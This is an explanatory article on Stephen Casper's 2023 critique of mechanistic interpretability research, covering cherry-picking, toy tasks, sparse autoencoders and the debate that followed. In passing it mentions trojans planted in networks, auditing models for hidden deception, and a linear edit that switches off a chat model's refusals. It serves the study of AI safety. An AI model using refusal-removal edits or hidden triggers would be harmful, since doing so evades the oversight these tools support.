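# Stephen Casper's "EIS VI" critique of mechanistic interpretability

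## What the post criticises and by what standard

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out the algorithm a neural network carries out. Researchers start with the individual parts of a trained network and build up to an account of how they produce its behaviour, much as an engineer might take apart a compiled program without its source code. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) contrasts this bottom-up approach with a top-down one, in which researchers start with a concept such as honesty and look for traces of it in the network's internal activity.

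In February 2023 Stephen Casper, then a PhD student in computer science at MIT, published "EIS VI: Critiques of Mechanistic Interpretability Work in AI Safety", a critique of the bottom-up work. It appeared on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people intend. Casper was himself an interpretability researcher. The Future of Life Institute, in a profile of him as a student, described him as particularly interested in mostly automated ways of finding and fixing flaws in neural networks. He is now an assistant professor of public policy at Harvard Kennedy School, after a research residency with the UK AI Security Institute.

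"EIS" stands for the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, a series of twelve posts that Casper began on 9 February 2023. Interest in interpretability had surged during 2022, and Casper cited a database of 5,199 papers on the subject. He argued that this research was "not very productive and may be on course to stay this way", both inside and outside AI safety, and admitted that his thesis was "intentionally baitey". He criticises the research in the third to sixth posts and makes proposals in the later ones. The sequence's index also lists three addenda. Casper wrote the first, *EIS XIII*, in May 2024 about new work from the AI company Anthropic. In it he complained of "streetlight demos", a phrase that does not appear in *EIS VI*.

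### The basic ideas

A neural network consists of many simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by learned weights, adds up the results and passes on a single number, its activation. In an image classifier, one neuron might have a high activation when the picture contains a car and a low one otherwise.

A feature is the property that such a neuron responds to. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and the central figure in this line of research, gives cars, curves, edges and floppy ears as examples in his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. A circuit is a group of neurons, together with the weights connecting them, that performs one identifiable task. Olah's example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier with neurons that detect curves. Neurons in earlier layers detect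 short edges, and the weights combine edges that lie along an arc into a curve.

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers often use feature visualization. They start with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjust its pixels to increase the neuron's activation. For a neuron that detects dogs, the result might be a jumble of snouts and fur. A simpler method is to run a large set of real photographs through the network and keep those that activate the neuron most. These are called dataset exemplars, and for the same neuron they would be ordinary pictures of dogs.

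Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, such as cats, foxes and the hoods of cars. A researcher cannot tell from such a neuron's activation alone which of these features is in the picture. Researchers can check what any neuron does by ablation, which means removing or neutralizing it and looking for a change in the network's behaviour. If a classifier can no longer recognise dogs without its supposed dog neuron, the network was relying on that neuron.

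Sparse autoencoders came to prominence after Casper's post, but much of the later evidence concerns them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned list. Researchers hope each feature will have a single meaning even where the neurons do not. In 2024 Anthropic trained one on its language model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature that activates strongly on text about the Golden Gate Bridge. According to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, this label is based only on the examples that activate the feature most, and the feature usually has nothing to do with the bridge when it is active.

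### The papers under criticism

Most of the work Casper criticises either appeared in *Distill*, an online machine-learning journal, or drew on the interpretability research that *Distill* published in the late 2010s. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah and colleagues, covers the method just described. *Zoom In* (2020), also by Olah and colleagues, argued that researchers could understand networks circuit by circuit. *Curve Detectors* (2020), by Nick Cammarata and colleagues, followed with a long study of the curve neurons in InceptionV1.

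Olah then moved to Anthropic, where he and other colleagues began studying transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Nelson Elhage and colleagues analysed small transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), and in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022) they proposed a design change intended to make neurons easier to interpret. Transformers also contain attention heads, components that move information from earlier words in a text to later ones. Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied one kind of attention head in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

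Two papers came from outside Anthropic. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, uses to pick the right name to complete a sentence. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where the count returns to zero after a fixed point.

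Casper writes that each paper on his list is open to at least one of his criticisms, but not necessarily to all of them. He adds that the criticisms apply "somewhat" to the research agendas that Anthropic, Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the start-up Conjecture had at the time. He includes causal scrubbing, Redwood's method for testing an explanation of a network by swapping out the internal activity that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checking whether the network's behaviour stays the same. He also includes mechanistic anomaly detection, ARC's plan to detect when a model produces an output for a different internal reason than usual.

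Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, objected to the inclusion of ARC. He commented under Casper's opening post that he would not call ARC's work interpretability because, as far as he understood, ARC was not directly trying to improve human understanding of AI systems. Casper replied that he had grouped ARC with the others on purpose, for reasons he gave in his second post. In that post, he declines to treat interpretability as a separate kind of activity. He regards a test-set score, an input that makes the model fail and a detailed story about a circuit all as facts that may or may not help someone who wants to do something with the model.

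### The engineer's standard

Casper explains this view with a parable. In 2015 users found that a Google image app had labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. Casper imagines two researchers who try to fix the fault. Alice, a highly skilled mechanistic interpretability researcher, identifies neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces and bodies, and publishes a detailed hypothesis about them with five types of evidence. When another researcher later edits the model as her hypothesis suggests, it classifies many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data, notices how few Black people it contains, and suggests making it more representative and retraining the model. This mostly fixes the problem without side effects.

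By Casper's standard, a method gets no credit for being difficult. Any method may be used to solve the problem, and all must pass the same test. Casper made up Alice's failure and Bob's success, so the story illustrates his standard but doesn't show which approach usually works better. He also allows that work like Alice's could lead to something useful later. Google's actual fix was cruder than either solution. A commenter on the post noted that, at least as of 2018, the company had stopped its app from labelling anything a gorilla.

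The third post uses the moral to grade evidence. Casper's example is a neuron whose feature visualization looks like dogs. A researcher who calls it a dog neuron because of the picture is relying on intuition, the lowest of Casper's three grades. Intuition can supply a hypothesis, but Casper objects when researchers treat that hypothesis as a conclusion.

Suppose the researcher then runs photographs through the network and finds that the neuron responds more consistently to dogs than to other things. This is a real test with a measurable result, but Casper still considers it weak and ad hoc. A neuron's activity can correlate with dogs even if the neuron is doing something much more complicated. The field also has no agreed test, so each team can choose a measure that makes its own method look good. Casper admits that he relied on weak proxy measures in a 2021 paper of his own.

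Casper is satisfied only when a researcher ablates the supposed dog neuron and the network stops recognising dogs, including dogs in pictures unlike its training data, but performs as before on everything else. The researcher can then use the interpretation to decide how to change the network and predict what the change would do. Casper wants interpretations evaluated by tasks like this, which an engineer would care about.

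He counts three kinds of task:

- predicting how a system will behave on new inputs, for instance by discovering a trojan, a hidden trigger that someone has planted in a network to make it misbehave;
- controlling what a system does by editing it, for instance to remove such a trojan;
- abandoning a network that does something nontrivial and replacing it with a simpler reverse-engineered alternative, such as an ordinary program.

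Casper also says, in the third post and again in the sixth, that tools should be competitive at these tasks. A competitive tool does at least as well as the best baselines (simpler or established methods for the same job) with comparable resources.

To see how often researchers met his standard, Casper looked up every paper with "interpretability" in its title at the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, the largest AI conference. He found four and judged that none connected its method to anything of practical value. The sample is small and includes no studies of circuits, so the result is better evidence about interpretability in general than about the work he criticises in the sixth post.

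In a May 2023 interview, the podcaster Daniel Filan asked Casper, in effect, why basic research should be held to an engineer's standard, suggesting that a science of what goes on inside networks could be valuable in its own right. Casper agreed that it could, but gave three reasons for stressing applications. First, if very capable AI systems arrive soon, people will need working tools soon. Second, most interpretability research in AI safety was already going into basic understanding, and he wanted a more even balance. Third, practical tests help show whether a field is making progress, which is hard to tell from exploration alone. He added that people had been making the same case for basic science since about 2017 without, in his view, any remarkable progress.

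Greenblatt raised a more specific difficulty under Casper's first post. Researchers may have a clear plan for tools that depends on components nobody has built yet, in which case the lack of useful tools today would not be worrying. Casper found this plausible but said he knew of no example worked out in detail. Nanda offered one. Networks seem to store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition, and he thought the field had to understand this before it could properly understand circuits in language models. Greenblatt suspected that many people in the field had only a rough idea that their work would help, and he worried that this could lead to a very poor use of resources. Much of the disagreement over Casper's standard is about how long a field with a plausible plan should have before it is expected to produce tools.

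### Concessions and charges

Casper calls the research he criticises valuable and foundational to his own thinking. He thinks Cammarata and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues were so thorough that they left little plausible doubt about how the circuits they studied worked. He praises Wang and colleagues for good ablation tests, and he finds all the papers fairly compelling on the mechanisms they describe. He also wants exploratory work with small models to continue, as long as researchers are honest that they are exploring and this work stops taking up the largest share of the field's effort.

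Casper thanks Olah and Nanda, two of the researchers he criticises, for commenting on the post before it appeared, though this does not mean that they agreed with it. He credits Nanda with correcting an earlier draft's mistake about Olsson and colleagues' argument.

Casper makes four criticisms of mechanistic interpretability research. He argues that researchers rely on hand-picked examples, which make their results look better than they are. He objects that they study toy tasks, so simple that a person could write a short program for them, and do not explain why they chose those tasks. He doubts that the method can scale to large networks while it depends on so much expert human effort. Finally, he says the field has failed to produce competitive tools that engineers can use on real problems.

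## Cherry-picked examples and claims that outrun them

Casper accuses papers of cherry-picking when they present one chosen example after another and draw general conclusions without measuring how often their methods work. He doesn't object to a striking opening figure, which can help a reader grasp an idea quickly, and he admits to using such figures himself.

Casper argues that papers such as *Feature Visualization* and *Zoom In* base much of their case on examples the researchers selected. A network contains so many neurons and possible groups of neurons, he says, that anyone who searches will find some that look coherent. He adds that plausible explanations reached in this way have failed to hold up on new data. He concludes that the examples don't show what is typical of a network and may not even show that the researchers fully understood the neurons they chose.

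Casper also worries that if a field rewards the best-looking results, researchers will develop methods that do well in the best case. People who want to find dangerous faults in AI systems need methods that also do well in the average and worst cases.

### Clear pictures and many neurons

To support the first premise, Casper points to the cover of *Feature Visualization*, whose images are easy to describe. He contrasts them with much murkier images chosen at random from OpenAI Microscope, a website that displays visualizations of the neurons in several image classifiers. Casper says that, in his experience, the murkier images are typical.

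The comparison is suggestive but not quite fair. Casper's random images come from a deep layer of Inception-v4, while the 2017 article took its cover images from several layers of InceptionV1, an earlier network. Some of the difference between the images may come from the network and the layer. Olah and his co-authors also published an online appendix where readers could browse the less attractive visualizations.

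The second premise is an instance of the multiple-testing problem. Suppose a network has 10,000 neurons, none with a single meaning, and each neuron's top images have a one-in-a-thousand chance of sharing a theme by coincidence. A researcher who picks one neuron in advance will rarely be fooled, but one who looks through all 10,000 should expect to find about ten that seem meaningful. If the neurons are independent, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%.

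The problem is worse for groups of neurons. The same network contains almost 50 million pairs, so at the same rate about 50,000 pairs would look meaningful by chance. The simplest correction is to divide the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall risk of a false discovery at 5% across 10,000 neurons, a researcher would need evidence so strong that it would appear by chance in only one of every 200,000 neurons. Casper complains that *Zoom In* makes no such correction.

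Suppose instead that 1,000 of the neurons do have a single meaning. The other 9,000 would produce about nine false matches, so more than 99% of the neurons that look meaningful would be genuine. A paper that cherry-picked twenty of the genuine ones could describe each correctly and still mislead readers about the whole network, because nine neurons in ten would not appear to have a single meaning.

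These rates are invented, and Casper doesn't estimate the real ones. His argument gives a reason to distrust a circuit when the only evidence for it is one suggestive picture, but it doesn't show how many published circuits are wrong. It is weaker when researchers test the same circuit in several independent ways, since a coincidence would have to pass every test. Casper accepts this for the curve detectors, though he calls explaining how a network detects curves a very simple task.

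### Three experiments behind the charge

Casper takes his example of a cherry-picked neuron from *Feature Visualization*, where Olah and his co-authors present optimized images for a neuron that seems to respond to cats, foxes and cars. They then support that interpretation with dataset exemplars, and Casper asks why a researcher shouldn't just use the exemplars.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues compared optimized images with real photographs in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw one kind or the other, all strongly activating the same part of InceptionV1, then chose which of two new photographs would activate that part more strongly. They chose correctly 82% of the time with the optimized images and 92% with the photographs, where guessing would give 50%. With only one reference image, the figures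 were 65% and 73%.

Photographs were more helpful than both hand-picked and randomly picked visualizations, so an unlucky selection doesn't explain the result. But people using the visualizations still did far better than guessing. The experiment shows that feature visualization was less useful than a simpler method for predicting responses to photographs. It doesn't directly test claims about circuits, because nobody had to say how one neuron affects another.

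A commenter under Casper's post replied that the 2017 article had already explained why optimization was useful. Photographs can't always separate what a neuron responds to from what usually appears with it. In the article's examples, photographs leave it unclear whether one neuron detects baseballs or stripes, and whether another detects animal faces or only snouts. An optimized image can help because the procedure adds only what increases the neuron's activation.

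The test by Borowski et al. was poorly suited to measuring this benefit because its questions used ordinary photographs. Faces and snouts nearly always appear together in such photographs, so a participant could confuse the two and still answer correctly. Casper accepted that feature visualization can add to what exemplars reveal, and said he had never heard anyone claim it was simply better. He still thought the original work would have been much stronger with more rigorous tests on tasks and less reliance on intuition.

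Exemplars can also mislead when they come from a single dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues collected the sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron in BERT, a Google language model, in each of four datasets, which included Wikipedia articles, books and questions from Quora. The top sentences from one dataset often shared an obvious theme, but the same neuron's top sentences from another could share a quite different one. A researcher with only one of the datasets would have found a convincing label and had no reason to doubt it.

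Bolukbasi and his co-authors found the same effect for combinations of neurons. They attribute it partly to each dataset covering only a narrow range of possible English sentences. Their result supports Casper's third premise and applies to the labels that researchers give SAE features based on top examples. It doesn't show that such labels are usually wrong in other models, and it isn't evidence against a circuit whose effects researchers have confirmed by ablation on varied data.

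Casper also cites *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2020), in which Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues searched for accurate subnetworks inside large image classifiers whose random weights were never trained. They gave each connection a score, kept the connections with the highest scores, and adjusted the scores to improve the subnetwork's accuracy. In an untrained Wide ResNet-50, they found a subnetwork that matched a smaller trained network, ResNet-34, at about 73% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of image.

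The whole untrained network couldn't classify images, so the subnetwork can't explain how it did so. The search built a classifier by deleting connections. Casper warns that researchers who look for a circuit that performs some task may be doing the same thing, and he wonders whether this happened with the circuit for choosing names that Wang and colleagues reported in GPT-2 small.

This is a good reason not to accept a circuit just because it can perform a task on its own. But Ramanujan and his co-authors searched over millions of connections, guided by the correct answers. A researcher who proposes a small circuit in a trained network has much less freedom to fit the data. Ablation also differs from testing a circuit on its own, because it measures whether the full network performs worse without the circuit.

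### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Since 2023, researchers have often replaced hand-picked examples with automatic scores for large numbers of features. This addresses part of Casper's complaint if the scores measure the right thing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on networks with random weights.

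They used the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with several random versions. In one, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same average and spread as the original weights. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. They also used each model as it was before training. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each word, so no word had a consistent representation.

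They then drew 100 random features from each SAE. One language model wrote an explanation of each feature based on text that activated it. Given that explanation and passages with some words marked, a model then judged whether the marked words were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance.

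The result was weaker in small models, where the random versions scored noticeably lower. Heap and colleagues note that earlier studies of a one-layer model and of chess-playing models had also found a clear difference between trained and random networks. They don't claim that SAE features from trained models are meaningless. An untrained network still carries information about which word it has received, so a feature that activates on one word can have a simple, correct explanation.

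A different measure did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas, while features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few words. Random sampling had removed the cherry-picking, but the test was still too easy for a high average score to be more than weak evidence that researchers have found something the model learned.

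### Claims about most neurons

In October 2026 Cammarata, who helped produce the early work, wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and Olah had misread an influential example. In 2019 they had found a circuit in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread a car feature across several unrelated dog neurons, and *Zoom In* used it to introduce superposition. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, writes that this was the only such circuit they showed and the only one he ever saw. He now thinks the network wasn't storing the car feature in those neurons, because nothing in later layers reads that combination of them.

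This is close to what Casper had warned about. A single selected circuit helped persuade much of the field that networks pack unrelated concepts together, an idea called superposition. Losing this example doesn't refute superposition, because researchers also had other reasons to believe in it, including experiments with small artificial models.

Cammarata makes his own general claim that most neurons are understandable after all. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each one a pole. From audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% remain unexplained.

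A percentage like this is an improvement on a gallery of examples, but it applies to the whole model only if the audited neurons are representative. Cammarata describes the audits as preliminary and says that the sets he examined more closely were "relatively small samples". He also warns that the figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (2026), a newsroomamerica.com summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, he now thinks that a neuron responding to both cats and cars detects a V shape common to both, which would count as one job. That explanation may be correct, but a researcher who can look for a shared property after seeing what a neuron responds to will often find one.

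The same article reports sceptical reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of ARC estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much.

Goodfire published stronger evidence in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to describe neurons in another Qwen model. A second model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would activate on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is fairly easy because even a vague description such as "chemistry" might be enough. In a harder test, they ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, which repaired 73% of the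 repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

They also reported that removing the weakest 92.2% of the model's neuron activations at each step increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. The figure came from one model and left out a component that is always active. inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* by testing 23 open models with the same limit on error. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of a word) fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which leaves a researcher with more active neurons to explain. inneratom-ai hadn't yet tested Cammarata's 90% estimate and planned a separate study of it.

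Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similarly optimistic conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work done through Anthropic's fellowship programme. They looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

Shone and Dunlap's 1% figure counts occasions, not polysemantic neurons. A neuron could contribute one concept on one occasion and an unrelated concept on another without adding to their total. One of their neurons helps a model produce the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the Gospel writer John. Its output is the same in both cases, though the subjects are otherwise unrelated.

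Choosing neurons by hand isn't always a fault. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap select neurons that look useful for safety work, then compare them with trained tools on detection and steering. The selection is part of the method being tested, so a bad choice will lower its score.

### The safety-washing charge

Casper raised the issue of cherry-picking again in May 2024, on the day Anthropic published its SAE paper on Claude 3 Sonnet. This time he also questioned the company's motives, writing that he was beginning to worry that its recent interpretability research "might be better explained by safety washing than practical safety work". Safety washing means using the language of safety to improve one's reputation.

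His evidence was mostly about presentation. He thought that statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" went well beyond what the experiments had established. The paper also didn't discuss earlier work on interpretability illusions, including work by Bolukbasi and his co-authors, although its method seemed vulnerable to such illusions. Casper said that peer review would normally catch these problems, but that Anthropic didn't submit its interpretability work for review. He also complained about the publicity around each new paper, and thought Anthropic had arranged for a *New York Times* article to appear alongside this one. He acknowledged that the article included useful criticism.

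Casper blamed this publicity for a viral claim that researchers would solve interpretability and that safe models would follow. He also thought it had contributed to a policy memo in which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz dismissed concerns that AI models are black boxes, saying that recent advances had "resolved this issue".

A commenter who agreed with most of the post thought this last accusation was unfair, because Anthropic's researchers had said clearly that much remained to be done. Olah had told the *New York Times* that there were "lots of other challenges ahead", and in the paper's section on the difficulty of evaluating SAEs, the researchers admitted that "it's unclear that they're really getting at the fundamental thing we care about". The commenter therefore blamed the investors for the false statement. Another commenter agreed, and said the investment firm had lied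 to governments and had not been misled by hype.

The dates partly support the objections. The memo was already circulating when Casper wrote, so the Claude 3 Sonnet paper can't have caused it, though Anthropic's earlier publicity might have. Casper called the objections "basically fair" and said that Olah and his colleagues did a good job of stating what they had yet to achieve. But he still thought one should ask where officials or members of the public get the idea that the problem is solved, and he expected that Anthropic's broad headline claims had contributed.

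Another commenter defended the paper's priorities. He said nobody had known whether SAEs would work on a large commercial model, and outside researchers couldn't run that experiment, though they could do some of the follow-up tests. He also thought it was legitimate to use eye-catching results to attract people to the field, but said he would move closer to Casper's view if Anthropic made no significant progress on testing robustness within a year.

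Greenblatt agreed with some of Casper's concerns but found the work useful. He thought that others had systematically overrated the team's earlier papers, that people on Twitter were overrating this one, and that the team could do more to prevent this. Overrating seemed especially harmful to him in a field that hopes to detect subtle and dangerous failures. Team members often talked about listing a model's features thoroughly enough to check it for hidden deception, which Greenblatt thought would probably require much better technology and far more precise results.

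Neither Greenblatt's comment nor the evidence about publicity establishes a motive, since people who sincerely believe that basic science will eventually make AI safer can also oversell their results. Casper's case that the claims were broader than the evidence is much stronger than his suggestion about why Anthropic made them. He described his post as a "curt editorial", praised the paper's "brilliant experiments" and said that SAE research wasn't entirely misguided.

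Anthropic's team has since shifted its priorities much nearer to what Casper had asked for. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had historically followed a long-term plan to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, it had moved substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months, such as investigating why models misbehave.

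## Toy tasks, convenient targets and human labour

Researchers can report every result they obtain and still give a false impression if they study only tasks that suit their method. Casper thinks this has happened in mechanistic interpretability. He argues that people need the research to find faults in AI systems when the stakes are high, but researchers keep explaining how networks perform simple tasks.

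### Four simple tasks

The curve detectors that Cammarata and colleagues studied in InceptionV1 combine edges into curves, which Casper says is exactly what anyone would expect.

Elhage et al. and Olsson et al. studied induction heads, which are attention heads that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Potter" followed "Harry" earlier and "Harry" appears again, an induction head finds the earlier "Harry" and makes "Potter" a more likely next word. Casper points out that a machine with two states could do this. The machine would move back through the text one word at a time until it found a match, then return the word that came next. He adds that the evidence from large models was mostly correlational.

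This simple description also leaves out most of what the heads do. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from December 2023, Nanda, Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood discussed replacing induction heads with a short program that performs only strict induction. They estimated that the program would recover perhaps 10–20% of the performance a model loses when researchers ablate the heads.

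The other two tasks are choosing the right name to complete a sentence (indirect object identification) and adding numbers as on a clock face.

### The rule and the roller skates

GPT-2 small usually completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained this with a circuit of 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. In their account, the circuit finds all the names in the text (Mary, John, John), discards any that appear more than once (John) and outputs the one that is left (Mary).

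Casper agrees that GPT-2 small isn't a toy model, but he says the task was cherry-picked. In his counterexample, Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates. The text ends "So Bob gave a gift of roller skates to". The names, in order, are Alice, Bob, Charlie, Charlie and Bob, so the rule discards Bob and Charlie and outputs Alice, which is wrong. Casper ran GPT-2 small on this text, and it correctly produced "Charlie".

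One sentence can't show how well the model handles such cases in general. It may have chosen Charlie for a shallow reason, such as the name being close to "roller skates". But the example does show that the rule covers only part of what the model can do. Wang and colleagues had themselves written that their tests pointed to gaps in their understanding.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes a test with sentences closer to the originals. In one variant, the researchers added "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so that both names appear twice and the rule leaves no name to output. In another, they mentioned Mary a third time, so a circuit that suppresses the most repeated name should wrongly answer "John". The circuit still worked on these variants. Its attention heads are therefore useful on a wider range of sentences, but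 they can't be working only in the way the rule describes.

The order of the names also affects how the model processes the sentence. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used SAE features to compare sentences that begin "When Mary and John" with ones that begin "When John and Mary". The results largely agreed with the published circuit but showed subtle differences in processing between the two orders, which earlier studies had treated as a single task.

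All of this stays close to the circuit's original setting, and researchers in 2026 were still using much the same sentences. Both *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) and *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) use a fixed list of templates filled in with different names, places and objects. How well the model does also depends on the scoring. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, the model only has to give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, and GPT-2 small is almost perfect. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model, presumably because the right name also had to be more likely than every other word.

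### Could a person have guessed the answer?

Casper also doubts that simple tasks can teach researchers much about difficult ones. People use neural networks for problems they don't know how to solve with an ordinary program. Casper argues that anyone who can easily write a program for a task can also easily guess what a network trained on it is doing, and then only has to check the guess. He expects the failures of advanced AI systems to have no such trivial explanation.

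Modular addition shows a gap in this argument. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. A programmer could do this in one line, and might expect the network to add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total is too large. The network did something quite different. It turned each number *a* into angles of the form 2π*ka*/113, for a few whole numbers *k*, and represented each angle by its sine and cosine. It then combined the angles for *a* and *b* using identities from trigonometry, such as

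cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

For each possible answer *c*, the network in effect calculated cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113). This reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct remainder. With only one value of *k*, some wrong answers would score 0.998, but adding the scores for several values of *k* widens the gap between the correct answer and the wrong ones.

A mathematician who thinks of remainders as positions on a clock might have proposed this method in advance, but it differs from the one-line program that makes the task look trivial. In his talk *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda compares networks to compiled programs. Knowing what either one calculates isn't enough to know how it does so. Casper's argument works better for curve detection, where the network used the expected mechanism.

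Casper's view of future failures is a prediction, and a complicated system can have a simple fault. Later in 2024, he praised Andy Arditi and colleagues for a "fairly clean" way to control whether a chat model refuses requests by making a simple linear change to the model's internal activity.

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* discusses a related problem. If researchers measure performance by how well a model predicts ordinary text, GPT-2 small already achieves most of GPT-4's performance. An explanation could therefore account for most of GPT-4's performance and miss everything that makes it more capable than GPT-2. One participant in the discussion thought an explanation might have to recover about 99% of performance to avoid this. Another replied that the important differences between models may lie in a few places, and that partially explaining those could still be useful.

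### Looking under the streetlight

In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (June 2023), Casper complained about "streetlight interpretability", and by 2024 he was writing about "streetlight demos". Both terms refer to an old joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. In a streetlight demo, researchers test their method on a target they chose because they already knew the method worked on it. This differs from cherry-picking, which means selecting the best results, because researchers could publish every result of a streetlight demo.

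Casper's example is Golden Gate Claude. After finding the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic released a version of the model with that feature kept strongly active, and the model brought up the bridge at every opportunity. Casper called this "an impressive feat of streetlight model editing". The demonstration showed that a feature could have a powerful effect on a commercial model, but the researchers chose what to demonstrate after they had found the feature. An engineer usually starts with a fault to fix, and the demonstration doesn't show how often an SAE will contain a feature that helps fix it.

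Casper suggested that researchers choose a list of edits in advance, perhaps from an earlier paper on model editing, then try to make them with SAEs and count the failures as well as the successes.

He also complained in 2023 that the papers on his list didn't explain their choice of tasks, so researchers could have tried several and published the one that worked. He gave no evidence that anyone did this, and there can be good reasons for a convenient choice. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* gives several for using indirect object identification. GPT-2 small gets some sentences right and others wrong, the answer is easy to score, and researchers can vary the sentences in a controlled way. They can also compare their findings with earlier work, which helps explain why a field can keep using the same convenient tasks for years.

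### Why study toys at all

Casper accepts exploratory work that researchers label as such, as long as they can always explain how it could plausibly lead to something practical. If the explanation depends on a tool that nobody is building, perhaps somebody should build it.

Superposition is the best-known attempt to meet this condition. In a comment on Casper's opening post, Lawrence Chan agreed with Nanda that superposition was an example of the missing components Greenblatt had described. Chan wrote that the usual approach of looking for each feature as a separate direction in the network's activity fails almost entirely because of superposition in models with more than one layer of neurons outside the attention heads.

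In *Toy Models of Superposition*, researchers at Anthropic had studied the problem by training very small networks on artificial data in which only a few features were present at a time. The networks could store more features than they had dimensions, though with some interference between features. This work helped lead to SAEs, and by 2024 Anthropic was using one on Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model. This doesn't show that the method was useful, or that real networks store features in the same way. Cammarata now doubts that they do in the neurons he has examined.

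Others defended toy problems more generally. One commenter said that they take few resources to work on and let researchers isolate a single difficulty, which suits methods too immature to justify a large investment. Another pointed out that toy problems have often led scientists to theories of the real world. Casper did not dispute this history, but replied that such work should at some point lead to competitive engineering.

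### Two networks with secret rules

In his next post after the critique, in February 2023, Casper set researchers a challenge with targets they couldn't choose. He invented two labelling rules, trained a small network on each and published the networks without the rules. Entrants had to recover each rule and explain how each network worked. He and Nanda offered $1,500 in charitable donations as prizes.

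One network sorted handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset, into two groups with 95.58% accuracy on new images. The other, a one-layer transformer, sorted pairs of whole numbers into two groups. Casper trained it on half of the possible pairs, and it labelled 97.27% of the rest correctly.

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the image challenge first. Casper's rule compared each image with one particular picture of the digit 1. Images very similar to it or very different from it got one label, and those in between got the other. Of the 200 neurons in the network's last hidden layer, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn identified 48 that detected the picture and 31 that detected its negative. The remaining 121 appeared to do nothing useful. They tested this explanation by causal scrubbing, which left 93–94% of the network's labels unchanged.

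Casper called the result a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. He regretted publishing the picture as a hint, because it let someone else find the rule just by experimenting with the network. But he was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it.

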